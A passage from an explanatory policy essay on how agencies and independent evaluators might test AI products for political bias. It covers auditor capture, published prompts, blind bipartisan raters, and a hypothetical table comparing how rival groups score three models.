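An agency could test for political leaning fairly easily by putting the same published prompts to every product on its shortlist, with any system prompt the supplier has added, and comparing the answers before signing a contract. A small city lacks the staff and bargaining power to do this alone, but it could use results that a federal agency published. Vought's memo doesn't require agencies to publish their results, so each buyer may have to run its own tests.

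### Testers with interests of their own

Critics of audits worry that companies will capture the auditors, who depend on them for work and access. Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets and reports the one that looks best. The Gujarat experiment is a good answer to the first worry, because it reduced false reports without replacing the auditors. Addressing the second requires a rule that the data or prompts be chosen before the audit starts.

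Independent evaluators don't depend on the companies in this way, but many have political views. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says independent platforms that monitor political bias in AI are urgently needed. If it ran one, progressives would probably distrust the scores. A university may not seem neutral to either side.

Evaluators can partly address this by publishing their prompts, the models' answers and the scoring. Readers who suspect bias can then look for it, and other researchers can repeat the test, as Phan and colleagues did with Anthropic's matched requests. The LessWrong post argues that the Washington Post's method "doesn't hold up", and readers can weigh that criticism against the original. But developers can train on published prompts, so evaluators would have to write new ones for each round, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

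Raters from both parties are another safeguard. In the Model Slant project, they also judged the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them, so they could not mark down a company they disliked. But the researchers chose the 30 questions, which limited the answers the raters could judge.

Several rival evaluators may be better than one that tries to satisfy everybody. Suppose a conservative group and a progressive group each score three models, with negative numbers to the left:

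| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative group's score | −40 | −25 | −5 |
| Progressive group's score | −15 | 0 | +20 |

The groups disagree about where the centre is, so their scores differ by 25 points for every model. The progressive group would call B neutral, while the conservative group would call it left-wing. But they agree that A is furthest left and C is furthest right, and they agree on how far apart the models are. A buyer could use those comparisons without deciding which group is right about the centre.

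Real evaluators won't differ so neatly. If the conservative group asks mostly about immigration and the progressive one mostly about abortion, they could rank the models in opposite orders, and each could be right about its own subject. A careful reader could still learn from the disagreement where to look more closely.
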